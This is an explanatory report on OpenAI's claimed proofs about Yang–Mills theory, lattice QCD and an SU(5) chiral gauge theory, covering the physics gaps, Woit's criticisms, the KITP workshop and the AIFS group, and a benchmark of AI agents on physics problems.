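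In an interacting theory, fluctuations at the scale of the grid could in principle carry this difference to longer distances. In Yang–Mills theory, gauge symmetry and the symmetry under 90° turns together rule out every direction-dependent term that could survive in the limit. Physicists would consider this a strong argument, but a proof must also bound the errors at every scale.

If every grid, including one rotated by 30°, led to the same limit, that limit would be unchanged by a 30° rotation. When only subsequences converge, the original and rotated grids may lead to different theories. Averaging one limit over all rotations would restore the symmetry but might destroy reflection positivity, because that condition picks out one direction as time and each rotated copy satisfies it for a different direction.

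The magnet shows how a theory can end up with more than one vacuum. If the edge of the box favours neither direction, the whole magnet points up half the time and down half the time, so the average spin is zero. But two distant spins still usually agree, and the average of their product is about 0.83. The limit is a mixture of two states, and the corresponding quantum theory has two vacuums.

A limit of Yang–Mills theories obtained by compactness could be a mixture of the same kind unless the proof rules it out. This would be less serious than it sounds, because mathematicians have general methods for splitting a mixture into parts that each have a single vacuum. They would then need to check that the parts are still Yang–Mills theories. Physicists expect the theory to have one vacuum in any case.

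The Clay problem requires a theory that satisfies the axioms, but not a proof that only one sequence of boxes leads to it. The missing uniqueness that Antipov reports is therefore not fatal in itself, but it removes the easiest way to prove rotational symmetry and leaves the question of the vacuum open.

Woit is right that a convergent subsequence would not be enough, and OpenAI should have explained in its announcement how its result relates to the exclusion. But he goes too far in calling the claim about the Clay problem untrue just because the proof uses compactness and does not establish a mass gap. If the theorem includes full rotational symmetry and the other axioms, OpenAI has a good claim to the existence part on the looser reading. Otherwise, the models have constructed a limit of Yang–Mills theories that has passed important tests but is not the theory Jaffe and Witten asked for.

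"Half the Millennium problem" is a poor description in either case. The Clay Institute offers no separate prize for existence, and proving existence and proving the mass gap are not equally difficult. OpenAI's models extended the construction to infinite space, at least in the weaker sense, without relying on the mass gap, which was expected to make this step manageable.

### The missing mass gap and confinement

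The theorem does not rule out particles with no mass. Simulations of the pure SU(3) theory, however, indicate that its lightest particle is a glueball, made only of gluons, with a mass nearly twice that of the proton. The theorem also does not predict a numerical value for any particle's mass.

A proof has to show that the gap stays above some fixed positive number however large the box is. A gap in every finite box would not be enough, because it could shrink to zero as the box grows. This happens with light, which has no gap in infinite space. In a box of side L with opposite faces joined, the longest possible light wave has length L. A photon of that wavelength has energy 2π/L, in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant divided by 2π are both 1. The gap is therefore 0.63 for a box of side 10 and 0.0063 for a box of side 1,000.

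The grid creates the opposite problem. A lattice mass gap, like the one that Douglas's project *lgt* establishes at very small β, is a rate of decay per grid step, and dividing it by the grid spacing a gives the mass in physical units. If the rate stays at 1 per step, the mass is 1 when a = 1 and 1,024 when a = 1/1,024, and it becomes infinite as a goes to 0. For the mass to stay finite, the rate per step has to fall in proportion to a, which takes β into the range where this method no longer works.

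The theorem also does not establish confinement, as the committee acknowledged from the start. Wilson's test for confinement uses a rectangular loop of links that extends a distance R in space and T in imaginary time. The loop represents a very heavy quark and antiquark held a distance R apart for a time T. If the average of the trace around the loop falls like exp(−σRT), where σ is a constant, the energy of the pair is σR, which grows without limit as they separate, so the quarks cannot escape. If the average falls only with the loop's perimeter, the energy levels off and they can.

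In the strong force, σ is a pull of about 15 tonnes' weight that stays the same however far apart the quarks are. This picture is cleanest in pure Yang–Mills theory, where no new quark–antiquark pair can form and break the string of field between the original quarks.

Antipov points out that the masses of the quarks make up very little of the mass of ordinary matter. Most of it comes from the motion of the particles inside protons and neutrons and from the energy of their interactions. Physicists would like to derive this from a rigorously defined theory, and for that they need QCD, which includes quarks. Even a complete solution of the Clay problem would not give them the mass of the proton, because the problem concerns a theory without quarks.

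## What do the QCD and Standard Model manuscripts contain?

The rest of OpenAI's manuscript covers two theories that add matter particles to the force field, an SU(3) theory with quarks and a chiral gauge theory based on SU(5). The results for both are much less certain than the result for pure Yang–Mills theory, the only one for which OpenAI announced a finished Lean version. In its fourth statement, the committee refers to "the various Lean proofs" but doesn't specify which theories they cover.

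The committee has not yet vouched for either proof. Douglas and colleagues don't describe in their statement the known problems they attached to the material. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit links to incomplete assessments but reports no verdict from them.

### Quarks on a grid

In lattice QCD, the quark fields sit on the grid points and the gluon matrices on the links between them. The Particle Data Group (2025), which compiles the standard reference tables of particle physics, says this defines QCD without relying on perturbation theory. OpenAI claims that an interacting theory with quarks exists in four-dimensional continuous space-time. The manuscript uses Wilson fermions, the oldest solution to a problem that always arises when putting quarks on a grid.

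The equation for a quark contains a derivative, which becomes a difference between neighbouring points on a grid with spacing a. For a wave with momentum p, this difference gives sin(ap)/a instead of p. The two are nearly equal when the wavelength is long. But the sine is zero at ap = π as well as at p = 0, so a wave that changes sign from each point to the next also behaves like a particle at rest. Each of the four components of the momentum can be 0 or π/a, which gives 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one.

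Wilson removed the 15 extra particles by adding the term

(1/a) Σ (1 − cos(ap_μ))

where the sum runs over the four directions. A component equal to 0 adds nothing, and a component equal to π/a adds 2/a. Four of the extra particles therefore get a mass of 2/a, six get 4/a, four get 6/a and one gets 8/a. All of them become infinitely heavy as a goes to zero.

The drawback of Wilson's term is that it breaks chiral symmetry. If quarks have no mass, the theory stays the same when one changes the phases of the left-handed and right-handed quarks separately. A mass connects the two kinds and breaks this symmetry. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) describes Wilson's term as a mass that depends on momentum, and it breaks the symmetry in the same way.

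Without the symmetry, nothing keeps the quark mass small. Fluctuations add a term of order g²/a to the mass, so anyone taking the continuum limit has to adjust the starting mass to cancel that term. If the adjustment is wrong, the quarks can become infinitely heavy and disappear, leaving pure Yang–Mills theory. The claim that SU(3) theories with Wilson fermions have a continuum limit could therefore be true even if the limit contained no quarks. A good test of OpenAI's claim would check that the quarks survive with finite masses, just as the committee had to check that the pure theory was really Yang–Mills theory.

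A major advantage of Wilson fermions is that lattice gauge theories with them satisfy reflection positivity, as Osterwalder and Seiler proved in 1978. The property therefore carries over to the limit, as it does for the force field alone.

### What the QCD proof leaves out

Woit found nothing in the QCD material about the physics one would like to see, such as low-mass pions, confinement and baryons. A proof that the theory exists doesn't need to cover these, so leaving them out is not a mistake, but they are most of what physicists use QCD to explain.

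Pions consist of a quark and an antiquark and have about 15% of the mass of a proton. Physicists explain their lightness by chiral symmetry. The up and down quarks are light enough to make this symmetry nearly exact, but the vacuum breaks it, and this combination requires the theory to contain very light particles. The square of the pion's mass is roughly proportional to the quark mass, so quarks a quarter as heavy would make pions half as heavy. Deriving this from the manuscript's construction would require proving that the chiral symmetry missing from Wilson's grid returns in the continuum limit, and then that the vacuum breaks it.

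The pions also change what one should hope to prove about a mass gap, because the gap in real QCD is the mass of the lightest pion, which depends on the quark masses as well as on the strong force. If the quarks had exactly zero mass, the pions would too, and the theory would have no gap.

Confinement is harder even to define once quarks are present. New quark–antiquark pairs can break the string between two quarks, so the energy in Wilson's loop test levels off with distance. QCD therefore fails the test even though no free quark escapes, and a theorem about confinement in QCD would need a different criterion.

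The proton is a baryon, a particle made of three quarks. Simulations already give its mass from first principles, Craig notes in a blog post summarised in Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). If OpenAI's proof is correct and the limit is the right theory, these simulations approximate something that exists. The proof does not bound their errors or show that the theory contains a proton.

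Neither OpenAI's announcement, as Woit quotes it, nor the committee's fourth statement specifies how many types of quark the theorem allows or what masses they can have. The number of types matters because quarks weaken asymptotic freedom. The SU(3) theory is asymptotically free with up to 16 types, and six exist in nature.

### Why the Standard Model needs a larger group

For the full Standard Model, the first obstacle is the U(1) force, which lacks asymptotic freedom. Unlike gluons, the U(1) field does not act on itself, so only matter particles change its coupling, and they make it grow at short distances.

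The table extends the earlier one-loop calculation to theories with matter. A positive number means the force weakens each time the distance halves.

| Theory | Change in 1/g² when the distance halves |
|---|---|
| Pure SU(3) Yang–Mills theory | +0.097 |
| QCD with six types of quark | +0.061 |
| U(1) part of the Standard Model | −0.060 |
| SU(5) with three generations of matter | +0.126 |

At the energies where physicists have measured it best, 1/g² for the U(1) force is about 7.8. If it falls by 0.060 per halving, it reaches zero after about 130 halvings, and the coupling becomes infinite. This has no practical importance, since physicists expect gravity to alter the physics after fewer than 60 halvings, but a continuum limit requires infinitely many. The one-loop formula fails before the coupling becomes infinite, and nobody knows how to control the theory beyond that point.

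In SU(5), the U(1) operation is one of 24 that share a single coupling. The interactions among the force fields outweigh the effect of the matter particles, so this coupling shrinks at short distances and a method like Balaban's has a chance of working.

### How the known particles fit into SU(5)

The particles also have to fit into SU(5). Each generation of matter in the Standard Model has 15 left-handed fields, counting each right-handed particle as its left-handed antiparticle. Five of these fields form a set called the 5-bar, and the other ten form a set called the 10. The operations of SU(5) mix fields only within each set.

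| Set | Left-handed particle | Colours | Electric charge | Sum of cubed charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bar | Down antiquark | 3 | +1/3 | +1/9 |
| 5-bar | Electron | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5-bar | Neutrino | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Up quark | 3 | +2/3 | +8/9 |
| 10 | Down quark | 3 | −1/3 | −1/9 |
| 10 | Up antiquark | 3 | −2/3 | −8/9 |
| 10 | Positron | 1 | +1 | +1 |

This arrangement explains why quarks have charges in thirds and why atoms are neutral, which the Standard Model leaves unexplained. The charges in any complete SU(5) set must add up to zero, so the charges of three down antiquarks must cancel the charge of one electron.

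The last column shows that the theory has no anomaly. An anomaly is a quantum effect that breaks a symmetry of the classical equations. If it breaks a gauge symmetry, the predictions depend on an arbitrary choice of gauge, and the theory is inconsistent. Each set of particles contributes to the anomaly in proportion to the sum of its cubed charges. This sum is −8/9 for the 5-bar and +8/9 for the 10, so the total is zero. Any other SU(5) charge with a non-zero sum of cubes would give the same ratio, so physicists usually write the two contributions as −1 and +1.

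A subtler kind of anomaly does not show up in this sum. Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, explains that SU(5) with these particles is free of that kind too. He uses this to show that the Standard Model has no anomalies of any kind, since its particles fit into SU(5).

### Craig's measure for left-handed particles

Wilson's method for removing the extra particles doesn't work in a chiral theory, where left-handed and right-handed fields carry different charges. The method adds a term connecting the two, which would break the gauge symmetry. According to Craig's blog post, which Woit quotes, OpenAI's SU(5) construction starts from overlap fermions instead.

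Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger developed overlap fermions in the 1990s. Craig writes Neuberger's version as

D = (1/a)(1 + γ₅ sign H)

where D replaces the derivative in the quark's equation. The matrix γ₅ has the value +1 for one handedness and −1 for the other. H is a modified form of Wilson's operator, and taking its sign replaces every positive eigenvalue by 1 and every negative one by −1. In the theory without forces, D gives each of the 15 extra particles a mass of 2/a. Martin Lüscher showed that it also keeps an exact chiral symmetry on the grid, provided one slightly changes what "left-handed" means.

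Because the changed definition depends on the gauge field, changing the matrices on the links also changes the space of left-handed fields over which one integrates, and the integral acquires an arbitrary phase. One has to choose this phase for every gauge field so that it varies smoothly, depends very little on distant links, and preserves gauge symmetry. Lüscher did this in 1998 for abelian groups such as U(1), where the order of multiplication doesn't matter. His method did not extend to the full Standard Model, partly because shrinking a non-abelian gauge field towards zero can temporarily increase its field strength.

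Craig's preprint, from early October, solves this by comparing grids of different fineness. He starts with SU(5) and one generation of particles, fills in a smooth gauge field between the original links, and samples it on finer and finer grids. If one follows a closed loop in the space of gauge fields, the left-handed fields come back multiplied by a phase, which the measure has to match. Let p₀ be this phase on the original grid and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the phases on three finer ones. Each comparison gives a ratio, and the intermediate phases cancel in the product:

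(p₀/p₁)(p₁/p₂)(p₂/p₃) = p₀/p₃

Craig proves that the phase on the finest grid approaches 1, so the product approaches p₀, which is the phase he needs.

This proof depends on anomaly cancellation. Cutting the grid spacing to a third multiplies the number of points by 81, so each point's contribution has to shrink by more than a factor of 81 for the sum to converge. The largest terms would shrink too slowly, but those from the 5-bar cancel those from the 10. Craig then restricts the result to the Standard Model's gauge group, for any number of generations.

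Craig's measure covers the U(1) force because he keeps the grid spacing fixed, which avoids the growth of the coupling at ever shorter distances. He also requires every plaquette to be close to the identity. Witten expects this restriction to become irrelevant in the continuum limit of an asymptotically free theory, because plaquettes far from the identity become so rare.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did much of the mathematics. Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* quotes Craig as saying that he proposed the strategy, that it changed over several rounds of work with Astra and outside experts, and that Astra led the final proof. Craig says he and his colleagues also proposed tests, including a check in Lean, which Astra carried out. According to Newsroom America, Craig had been unable to prove that his strategy worked in every case it needed to cover.

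Woit called the result a "modest advance over Lüscher" and thought the approach had stalled for good reason, though he said he hadn't tried to follow the details. Witten was more impressed, writing that Craig had overcome the difficulties and finally constructed a lattice version of chiral gauge theories general enough to include the Standard Model. Witten's opinion deserves more weight on the lattice problem, because he worked through it closely enough to find a variant. But Woit is right that a theory on a grid is still far from a theory in the continuum, and Craig presents his result as only a "candidate" definition.

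In Witten's variant, only the gauge field is on a grid. He fills in a smooth field between the links, as Craig does, but uses fermions in continuous space, where physicists already know how to define the phase. Because the fermions are not on the grid, the problem of extra particles does not arise. Hsu proposed the same approach independently in *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* (2026). Witten's version works for any compact gauge group and any anomaly-free set of fermions. He shows that a computer could evaluate it in principle, but not with the usual random sampling.

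### Weights that are not positive

Random sampling fails because the weight of a configuration in a chiral theory is generally a complex number, which can't serve as a probability. Complex weights also undermine the easiest way to prove that a limit exists.

With positive weights, the average of a quantity that lies between −1 and 1 also lies between −1 and 1, and the compactness argument for an infinite grid depends on this. With negative weights, the average can fall outside that range. If a quantity equals 1 in a configuration with weight 1, and −1 in a configuration with weight −0.9, its average is (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19. The average could be arbitrarily large if the total weight were close enough to zero. OpenAI's SU(5) proof therefore needs another way to keep the averages bounded as the box grows, and this would be a good place for the committee to start checking.

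Reflection positivity could supply such bounds, but the SU(5) theory probably doesn't have it on the grid. In *On reflection positivity of lattice chiral fermions*, Lu and Shao (2026) prove that a single left-handed overlap fermion without forces is not reflection positive in two or four dimensions, for any reflection that respects locality and some basic symmetries.

The argument is about the shape of the space of left-handed fields. At each momentum, the left-handed condition selects certain directions among the fermion's components. These directions twist as the momentum runs through its possible values on the grid. If the theory were reflection positive, one could choose a non-zero allowed direction at every momentum without sudden jumps. The twist makes this impossible, for much the same reason that nobody can comb the hair on a ball flat everywhere.

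The theorem covers only fermions without forces, but Lu and Shao write that it suggests the same failure in gauge theories based on these fermions, including Craig's. It doesn't apply to Hsu and Witten's approach, which never puts the fermions on a grid. It also doesn't affect the QCD construction, because its Wilson fermions are reflection positive.

A theory that lacks reflection positivity on the lattice could still gain it in the continuum limit. Lu and Shao leave this possibility open, and mention that many of the lattice actions used for QCD lack the property and still give results that agree with experiment. But a proof cannot rely on agreement with experiment. If the SU(5) theory lacks reflection positivity on the lattice, OpenAI's models would have had to prove it directly for the limit, which in the pure theory inherits it from the lattice.

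If they did not, they may have constructed a consistent set of correlations in imaginary time that corresponds to no quantum theory in real time. Woit reports that Craig has not shown reflection positivity for his own construction, and Woit says he is confused about what is known in the continuum limit. This question is more basic than whether the theory resembles the Standard Model, because without reflection positivity or a substitute, "existence" would mean much less for SU(5) than for pure Yang–Mills theory.

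### Is it a completion of the Standard Model?

OpenAI's phrase "a unified completion of the Standard Model" implies much more than Craig's later description on the company's blog, which mentions only the force fields and matter particles.

On 25 November, Woit called OpenAI's wording "simply fraudulent". He argues that the theory "definitely has nothing to do with the Standard Model" because it has no Higgs field and breaks neither the electroweak symmetry nor the larger SU(5) symmetry.

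Both kinds of symmetry breaking are needed to reproduce the world we observe. The simplest complete SU(5) theory has a set of 24 Higgs fields that separates the strong force from the electroweak force and makes 12 of the 24 force fields extremely heavy. A second set of five gives mass to the carriers of the weak force and to the quarks and electrons. Without these Higgs fields, all 24 force fields are equivalent. An electron can then turn into an antiquark as easily as one colour of quark turns into another, and physicists expect the single strong force to confine both electrons and quarks, so there would be no atoms.

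A completion of the Standard Model should reduce to the Standard Model at longer distances, and OpenAI's SU(5) theory doesn't do so at any distance. Even at extremely short distances, the Standard Model has a Higgs field that interacts with the other particles, so the fact that masses matter little there doesn't justify the word "completion". DoNews understood the announcement as a claim about these very small scales.

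The Higgs field is also one of the hardest parts of the Standard Model to construct, so its absence is a large gap in the result. It has the same kind of self-interaction as the field in φ⁴ theory, which on its own becomes trivial in four dimensions. Other forces and particles can prevent this only in special models. OpenAI's models avoided the problem of the U(1) coupling by moving to SU(5), but the Higgs fields needed to break SU(5) down to the Standard Model's symmetry group would probably introduce a similar problem.

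Experiments have also excluded the simplest SU(5) theory with Higgs fields. Its 12 heavy force fields can turn quarks into positrons, so protons should occasionally decay, most often into a positron and a neutral pion. Calculations in the early 1980s gave the proton a lifetime of at most about 10³¹ years. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors about 22,500 tonnes of water, which contain roughly 7.5 × 10³³ protons. If the proton's lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 750 of these protons would decay each year.

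Researchers at Super-Kamiokande have found no convincing case of this decay. In 2020 they reported that the proton's lifetime for it must exceed 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, over a thousand times the prediction. A limit of about 6.5 × 10³¹ years from the IMB detector in the United States had already cast serious doubt on the simplest theory in 1983. More complicated SU(5) theories can still satisfy these limits. The limits don't apply directly to OpenAI's theory, which has no symmetry breaking and therefore no ordinary protons, but they mean that adding the simplest Higgs fields would not make it a correct description of nature.

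Woit is right about the missing physics but exaggerates when he says that the theory has nothing to do with the Standard Model. It contains all of the Standard Model's force fields and matter particles with the right charges, and if the proof is correct, a rigorous continuum limit of any such chiral theory would be a major result. The charge of fraud requires an intent to deceive, and Woit offers no direct evidence of one. OpenAI published Craig's more accurate description three weeks after the announcement and ten days before outsiders could read the proof, so it probably wasn't planning to hide what the theory was. Still, "Completion of the Standard Model" was a seriously misleading name for the theory.

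## What is known about the group formed after the KITP workshop?

The week-long KITP workshop ended on Friday 23 October, three days before OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof. Woit linked the workshop to a secret group, now called the Alignment Institute for Fundamental Science (AIFS). There is little doubt that the group exists, because Woit has quoted from its website. It is much less certain that the group has been getting special access to AI models.

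### Who organised the workshop

KITP's workshop page, *Intermediate-Scale AI for Physics*, lists the coordinators as Nathaniel Craig, Xiao-Liang Qi, Dan Roberts, Eva Silverstein, Andrew Strominger and Xi Yin. They wanted to help theoretical physicists talk to each other and to the "frontier labs", the companies that build the most capable AI models. The page does not mention OpenAI.

Roberts was the OpenAI employee, and the other five were the visiting scientists. According to Woit, Craig mentioned these positions in his recorded introduction and added that "this is not an OpenAI program". As far as Woit could tell, the organisers did not publicly mention their connection to OpenAI anywhere else.

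Craig's statement may well be accurate. KITP hosted the workshop, and Woit offers no evidence that OpenAI paid for it or chose the topics, so he goes too far in calling it an "OpenAI conference". But everyone who planned this dialogue between physicists and the labs had a position at one of the labs. KITP could have disclosed this in one line on the workshop's page.

Woit describes the workshop as invitation-only. He could not find it in KITP's list of upcoming conferences, and an archived copy of the page from before the event had no speaker list, schedule or registration instructions. This supports his description, but he doesn't explain who chose the participants or how.

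Woit also suggests that the organisers were very likely earning a lot of money. He cites a source that gives the average pay of OpenAI research scientists at one grade as $1.45 million a year, and he had heard of at least one package of $2 million for a mathematician or physicist. He gives no figure for any of the six. These figures are a poor guide to what the five visiting scientists earned, because their terms may have been quite different from those of permanent staff.

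One of them, Yin, soon announced that he was leaving OpenAI "to pursue a new direction". Woit did not know what that direction was and did not connect it with the secret group.

### The sessions that KITP did not record

KITP posted a schedule and some videos at the beginning of November. In his introduction, Craig had told participants that KITP's policy was not to record "discussions". Woit found two group sessions on the schedule labelled as panels, which KITP had recorded, and six labelled as discussions, which it had not. KITP recorded none of the sessions on relations between theoretical physicists and the labs. The organisers had also labelled the only single-speaker talk by an OpenAI employee as a discussion.

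Woit then checked KITP's previous ten conferences and found several discussion sessions, all of which KITP had posted on video. This makes the policy Craig cited look unusual, but Woit was comparing the workshop with conferences, and KITP calls it a "program", so a different rule may have applied.

There are also ordinary reasons not to record a session. Without a camera, company employees can talk more freely about unfinished work, and academics can criticize the companies more bluntly. But this means outsiders could watch much of the workshop without learning anything about what the physicists and the labs wanted from each other. If the participants discussed forming a group to negotiate with the labs, they probably did so in an unrecorded session or over coffee.

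The organisers listed some sessions as "academics only". Woit later heard that many participants had been afraid the labs would exploit their ideas. He does not say whether the five visiting scientists counted as academics. If they did, people with positions at OpenAI could attend sessions meant to exclude the labs.

### Did the organisers know what OpenAI was about to announce?

Woit presumes that they did, and that they kept quiet so that OpenAI could attract a lot of attention a few days later. He infers this without citing a document or a witness, and he had already suspected something similar before he saw the schedule or Craig's introduction.

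The first half of the inference is plausible. OpenAI finished the Lean version of its Yang–Mills proof on 16 October, a week before the workshop ended, so by then it must have been preparing the announcement. Craig had been working at OpenAI on chiral gauge theory, the subject of the most ambitious part of the claim. But companies often share such news only with the people who need it, and a visiting scientist working on something else might not have heard. It is quite possible that only some of the six knew.

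David Gross almost certainly knew, since OpenAI must already have approached him about the committee. Woit doesn't mention whether he attended the workshop.

Woit's second claim, about the motive, has less support. Anyone at OpenAI who knew about the proof probably had a duty of confidentiality, which is enough to explain their silence whether or not they cared about publicity. The silence still disadvantaged the other participants, who spent a week discussing how physicists should deal with the labs without knowing that one lab was about to announce an important proof that most of them would not be allowed to read.

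### What Woit heard about the group

In *Getting Access*, Woit described his claims about the group as "odd things" he had been hearing, and named no source. He had heard that the workshop led to a small secret group of theorists in the United States who work on quantum gravity and quantum field theory. They reportedly had a channel on the workplace messaging service Slack and were "in the process of getting preferred access to models and compute" (computing time) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group reportedly had no members from other countries, but had set up a committee to consider admitting some, and planned to open up to many more people in the long term.

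He later added an update saying that the group had a name, a mission statement and a website, but that its membership was still secret. In a second update, he linked to much more information about AIFS, described its members and advisory board in general terms, and passed on a new rumour about how much compute it hoped to get.

The table sorts the main claims about the workshop and the group by the evidence for them.

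| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The six named theorists organised the workshop | The workshop's own page | KITP confirms it |
| All six had positions at OpenAI | Craig's recorded introduction, as Woit describes it | Woit alone, but anyone can check the recording |
| A small group works on quantum gravity and quantum field theory | Hearsay, then AIFS's own words as Woit quotes them | Well supported, though only through Woit |
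| The group plans to give many more people access | Hearsay, then AIFS's own words as Woit quotes them | Well supported as a promise |
| The group came out of the workshop | Hearsay | Woit alone |
| The group has only US members and a committee to consider others | Hearsay | Woit alone |
| The group has a Slack channel | Hearsay | Woit alone |
| The group is getting preferred access from three labs | Hearsay | Woit alone, and he later left out OpenAI |
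| The group's membership is secret | Woit's first update | Probably out of date |
| The group expects compute worth tens of millions of dollars | Hearsay about a plan | Woit alone |

KITP's page and the passages that Woit quotes from AIFS don't contradict any of these claims, but this is weak support because they don't mention most of them.

The order of events better supports Woit's account. He described a small group working on quantum gravity and field theory, with plans to expand, before it had a public name. AIFS later described itself in much the same way. His informant was therefore probably well placed to know about the group, perhaps as a workshop participant or someone the group had approached. This makes the rest of the account more believable, but the informant could still be wrong about the group's negotiations with three companies, which fewer people would know about first-hand.

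It is also unclear from AIFS's self-description whether the group started at the workshop. Participants may have formed it there, or some of them may have been planning it already and used the week to recruit. The workshop's published aim was to get theorists talking to each other and to the labs, so a joint approach to the labs would be a natural outcome. Woit claims only that the workshop led to the group, not that the six organisers founded it or belong to it.

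The restriction to the United States matters more than the Slack channel, because physicists in many countries work on these subjects, while many research groups use Slack. Woit doesn't specify whether the restriction depends on citizenship or on where a theorist works, and many theorists at American universities are citizens of other countries.

The claim about preferred access is the most serious and the vaguest. It could mean that members use unreleased models, or that they use public ones with higher limits or at a lower price. Only access to unreleased models would let them do things that no other physicist could pay to do. It is also unclear from Woit's wording how far the group had got. He wrote in the original post that it was "in the process" of getting access, and in the later update that it was "planning on getting" compute. He has not claimed that any member has used a model on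 special terms through AIFS.

### How AIFS describes itself

In the mission statement that Woit quotes, AIFS says it is building a "collaborative platform" that will offer researchers "the resources and support to explore new styles of collaboration" and new ways of doing science. AIFS is currently a pilot programme for a small group. It promises to broaden the pilot soon and eventually provide "broad access to AI resources".

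The pilot covers quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and strongly interacting quantum field theory, where the forces are too strong for perturbation theory to work. Yang–Mills theory at long distances is the standard example of the second, so AIFS could well end up working on confinement and the mass gap.

In AI research, "alignment" usually means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AIFS may mean something else by the word in its name, because the passages Woit quotes are about resources for physicists and have nothing to do with AI safety.

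It is reasonable to test a new service with a few dozen users, who can find out which tools are useful and how much they cost before thousands of people depend on them. It is less clear why a pilot would need to keep its members' names secret. The group may have wanted to avoid attention while it negotiated, or feared getting too many requests from colleagues. But while the names were secret, other physicists couldn't tell whether a colleague who praised an AI company, or who advised a university on which models to buy, was hoping for free compute from that company.

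The group seems to have become less secretive since then. In his second update, Woit describes the membership as "very heavy with string theorists" and says the advisory board consists entirely of senior string theorists who are not known for expertise in AI. He makes these remarks after linking to new information about AIFS and doesn't present them as rumours, so he had probably seen a list of names, though he doesn't repeat any.

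Woit has a long dispute with string theory, so he was likely to dislike such a board. Many theorists who work on quantum gravity in the United States are string theorists, and one would expect a pilot on that subject to include a lot of them. His criticism is stronger for the other half of the programme, which covers strongly interacting field theory. Many specialists in that field simulate QCD on a lattice, and they have more experience than other physicists in allocating large amounts of computer time. If Woit's description is right, none of them sits on the board unless they are also string theorists.

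### The "Virtual Lab" and who would supply it

In the same update, Woit writes that he has heard AIFS is "planning on getting tens of millions of dollars worth of compute". Members would use it through a "Virtual Lab" that AIFS controls. A fairly small group would get access first, and the wider theory community supposedly later.

Woit gives the suppliers as "Google/DeepMind/Anthropic", which is two companies, since Google DeepMind is part of Google. OpenAI, which was first on his original list, is missing. It may have declined, still be negotiating, or be offering its models under a separate arrangement, or Woit may have left it out by mistake. If OpenAI isn't involved, AIFS is not an OpenAI project, even though the people who ran the workshop all worked there.

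Physicists already get free access to AI on a much smaller scale. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports that OpenAI gives Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, a high-tier ChatGPT subscription because it likes to see physicists using its models. OpenAI chooses the recipient in that case, whereas AIFS would decide which physicists get the compute in a Virtual Lab.

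Physicists may be better than a company's marketing staff at judging which projects deserve support, but they would also be judging their own projects and those of their friends and rivals. Committees that allocate time on telescopes and supercomputers have the same problem and usually deal with it by inviting proposals from anyone eligible and publishing the criteria. Woit mentions no such procedure at AIFS, though it may be too early for one.

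Tens of millions of dollars would be an enormous amount for a small group of theorists. In tests that Kagan-Kans describes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved research problems that take a leading physicist about a day, for less than $3 per correct answer on average. At that price, $20 million would pay for more than six million answers, which is more questions than a small group could think of.

If the rumoured figure is right, the compute must be for something else. The members may want to run large teams of AI agents for weeks on a single problem, which is probably closer to what a proof of over a thousand pages requires. Or the figure may cover the later stage, when many more people would have access. Split among 20 people, $20 million is $1 million each, but among 2,000 it is only $10,000. It is therefore hard to judge from Woit's figure how privileged the members would be without knowing how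 many people would share the money and when.

The figure may also overstate what the companies would be giving up, because a company can value donated compute at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what it costs to provide. AIFS also can't pay salaries with compute. Woit does not report whether the institute has any money or where it comes from.

### Is anyone in both groups?

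AIFS is a different group from the committee that held OpenAI's proofs, though the two are easy to confuse because Woit complained about both in the same post and both are connected to KITP. AIFS wants access to AI models, and Woit has never suggested that AIFS members saw the proofs early.

What Woit has written doesn't show whether any of the committee's five members belongs to AIFS. His description of the advisory board doesn't rule it out. Gross, Klebanov and Nekrasov are senior theorists who have worked on string theory, but so are dozens of other people. Douglas has also worked on string theory, but he fits the description less well because he is known for his work on AI and mathematics. Jaffe, a mathematical physicist, is the least likely of the five to be on a board of string theorists.

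Woit mentioned no overlap between the two groups, which is weak evidence that there is none. He spent a month attacking the committee and was writing about both groups in late November, so he would probably have said so if he had found Gross or another committee member among the names at AIFS.

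## How much does access to unreleased models matter in theoretical physics?

Access to unreleased models matters little for most calculations, because anyone can pay for models that already do them well. It matters more for problems as large as the existence of Yang–Mills theory, for which OpenAI had an unreleased model and enough computing power to run thousands of copies at once. A physicist outside the AI companies has neither. So how much AIFS's members would gain from the access they are reportedly seeking depends on the kind of work they want to do.

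### What a physicist can already buy

The best evidence on public models comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, which are models combined with software that lets them run code and search the web. Its 50 problems came from invited physicists, and the answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed something in one of their recent papers and redid the calculation.

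One problem asks for a quantity in a four-dimensional model of a black hole, while the published calculation is in five dimensions. The new equations have no exact solution, so the solver must adapt the old ones and write a program that handles their singular points. Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote the original paper and coordinated the test, took about a day to do this. The other problems range from fluid flow to gravitation. Seven are in quantum field theory and three concern lattice theories.

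The team asked for numerical answers and graded only those, because a formula can be written in many equivalent ways. Each agent got one prompt per problem, no hints, and usually up to eight hours on a modest virtual machine. The team ran the full set of problems once with web search and once without.

| Model | Right answers with web search | Right answers without | Cost per problem with web search |
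|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | About $1.80, on a flat-rate plan |

All five were available to the public, and the final runs cost less than $1,200 in total. Kagan-Kans reports that Astra initially scored nearly 90%, but when the team showed it the official solutions, its response was that the physicists had made the mistakes. The physicists checked and agreed, which left Astra with one missed problem. No other model solved that problem either. It required finding an equation that would produce a given curve and involved some wordplay.

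A single run of 50 problems leaves some uncertainty, but an agent with a true success rate of 90% would solve at least 49 only about 3% of the time. Some contributors had used AI to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers had leaked to the models. One of the two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, though Google's model came a distant third.

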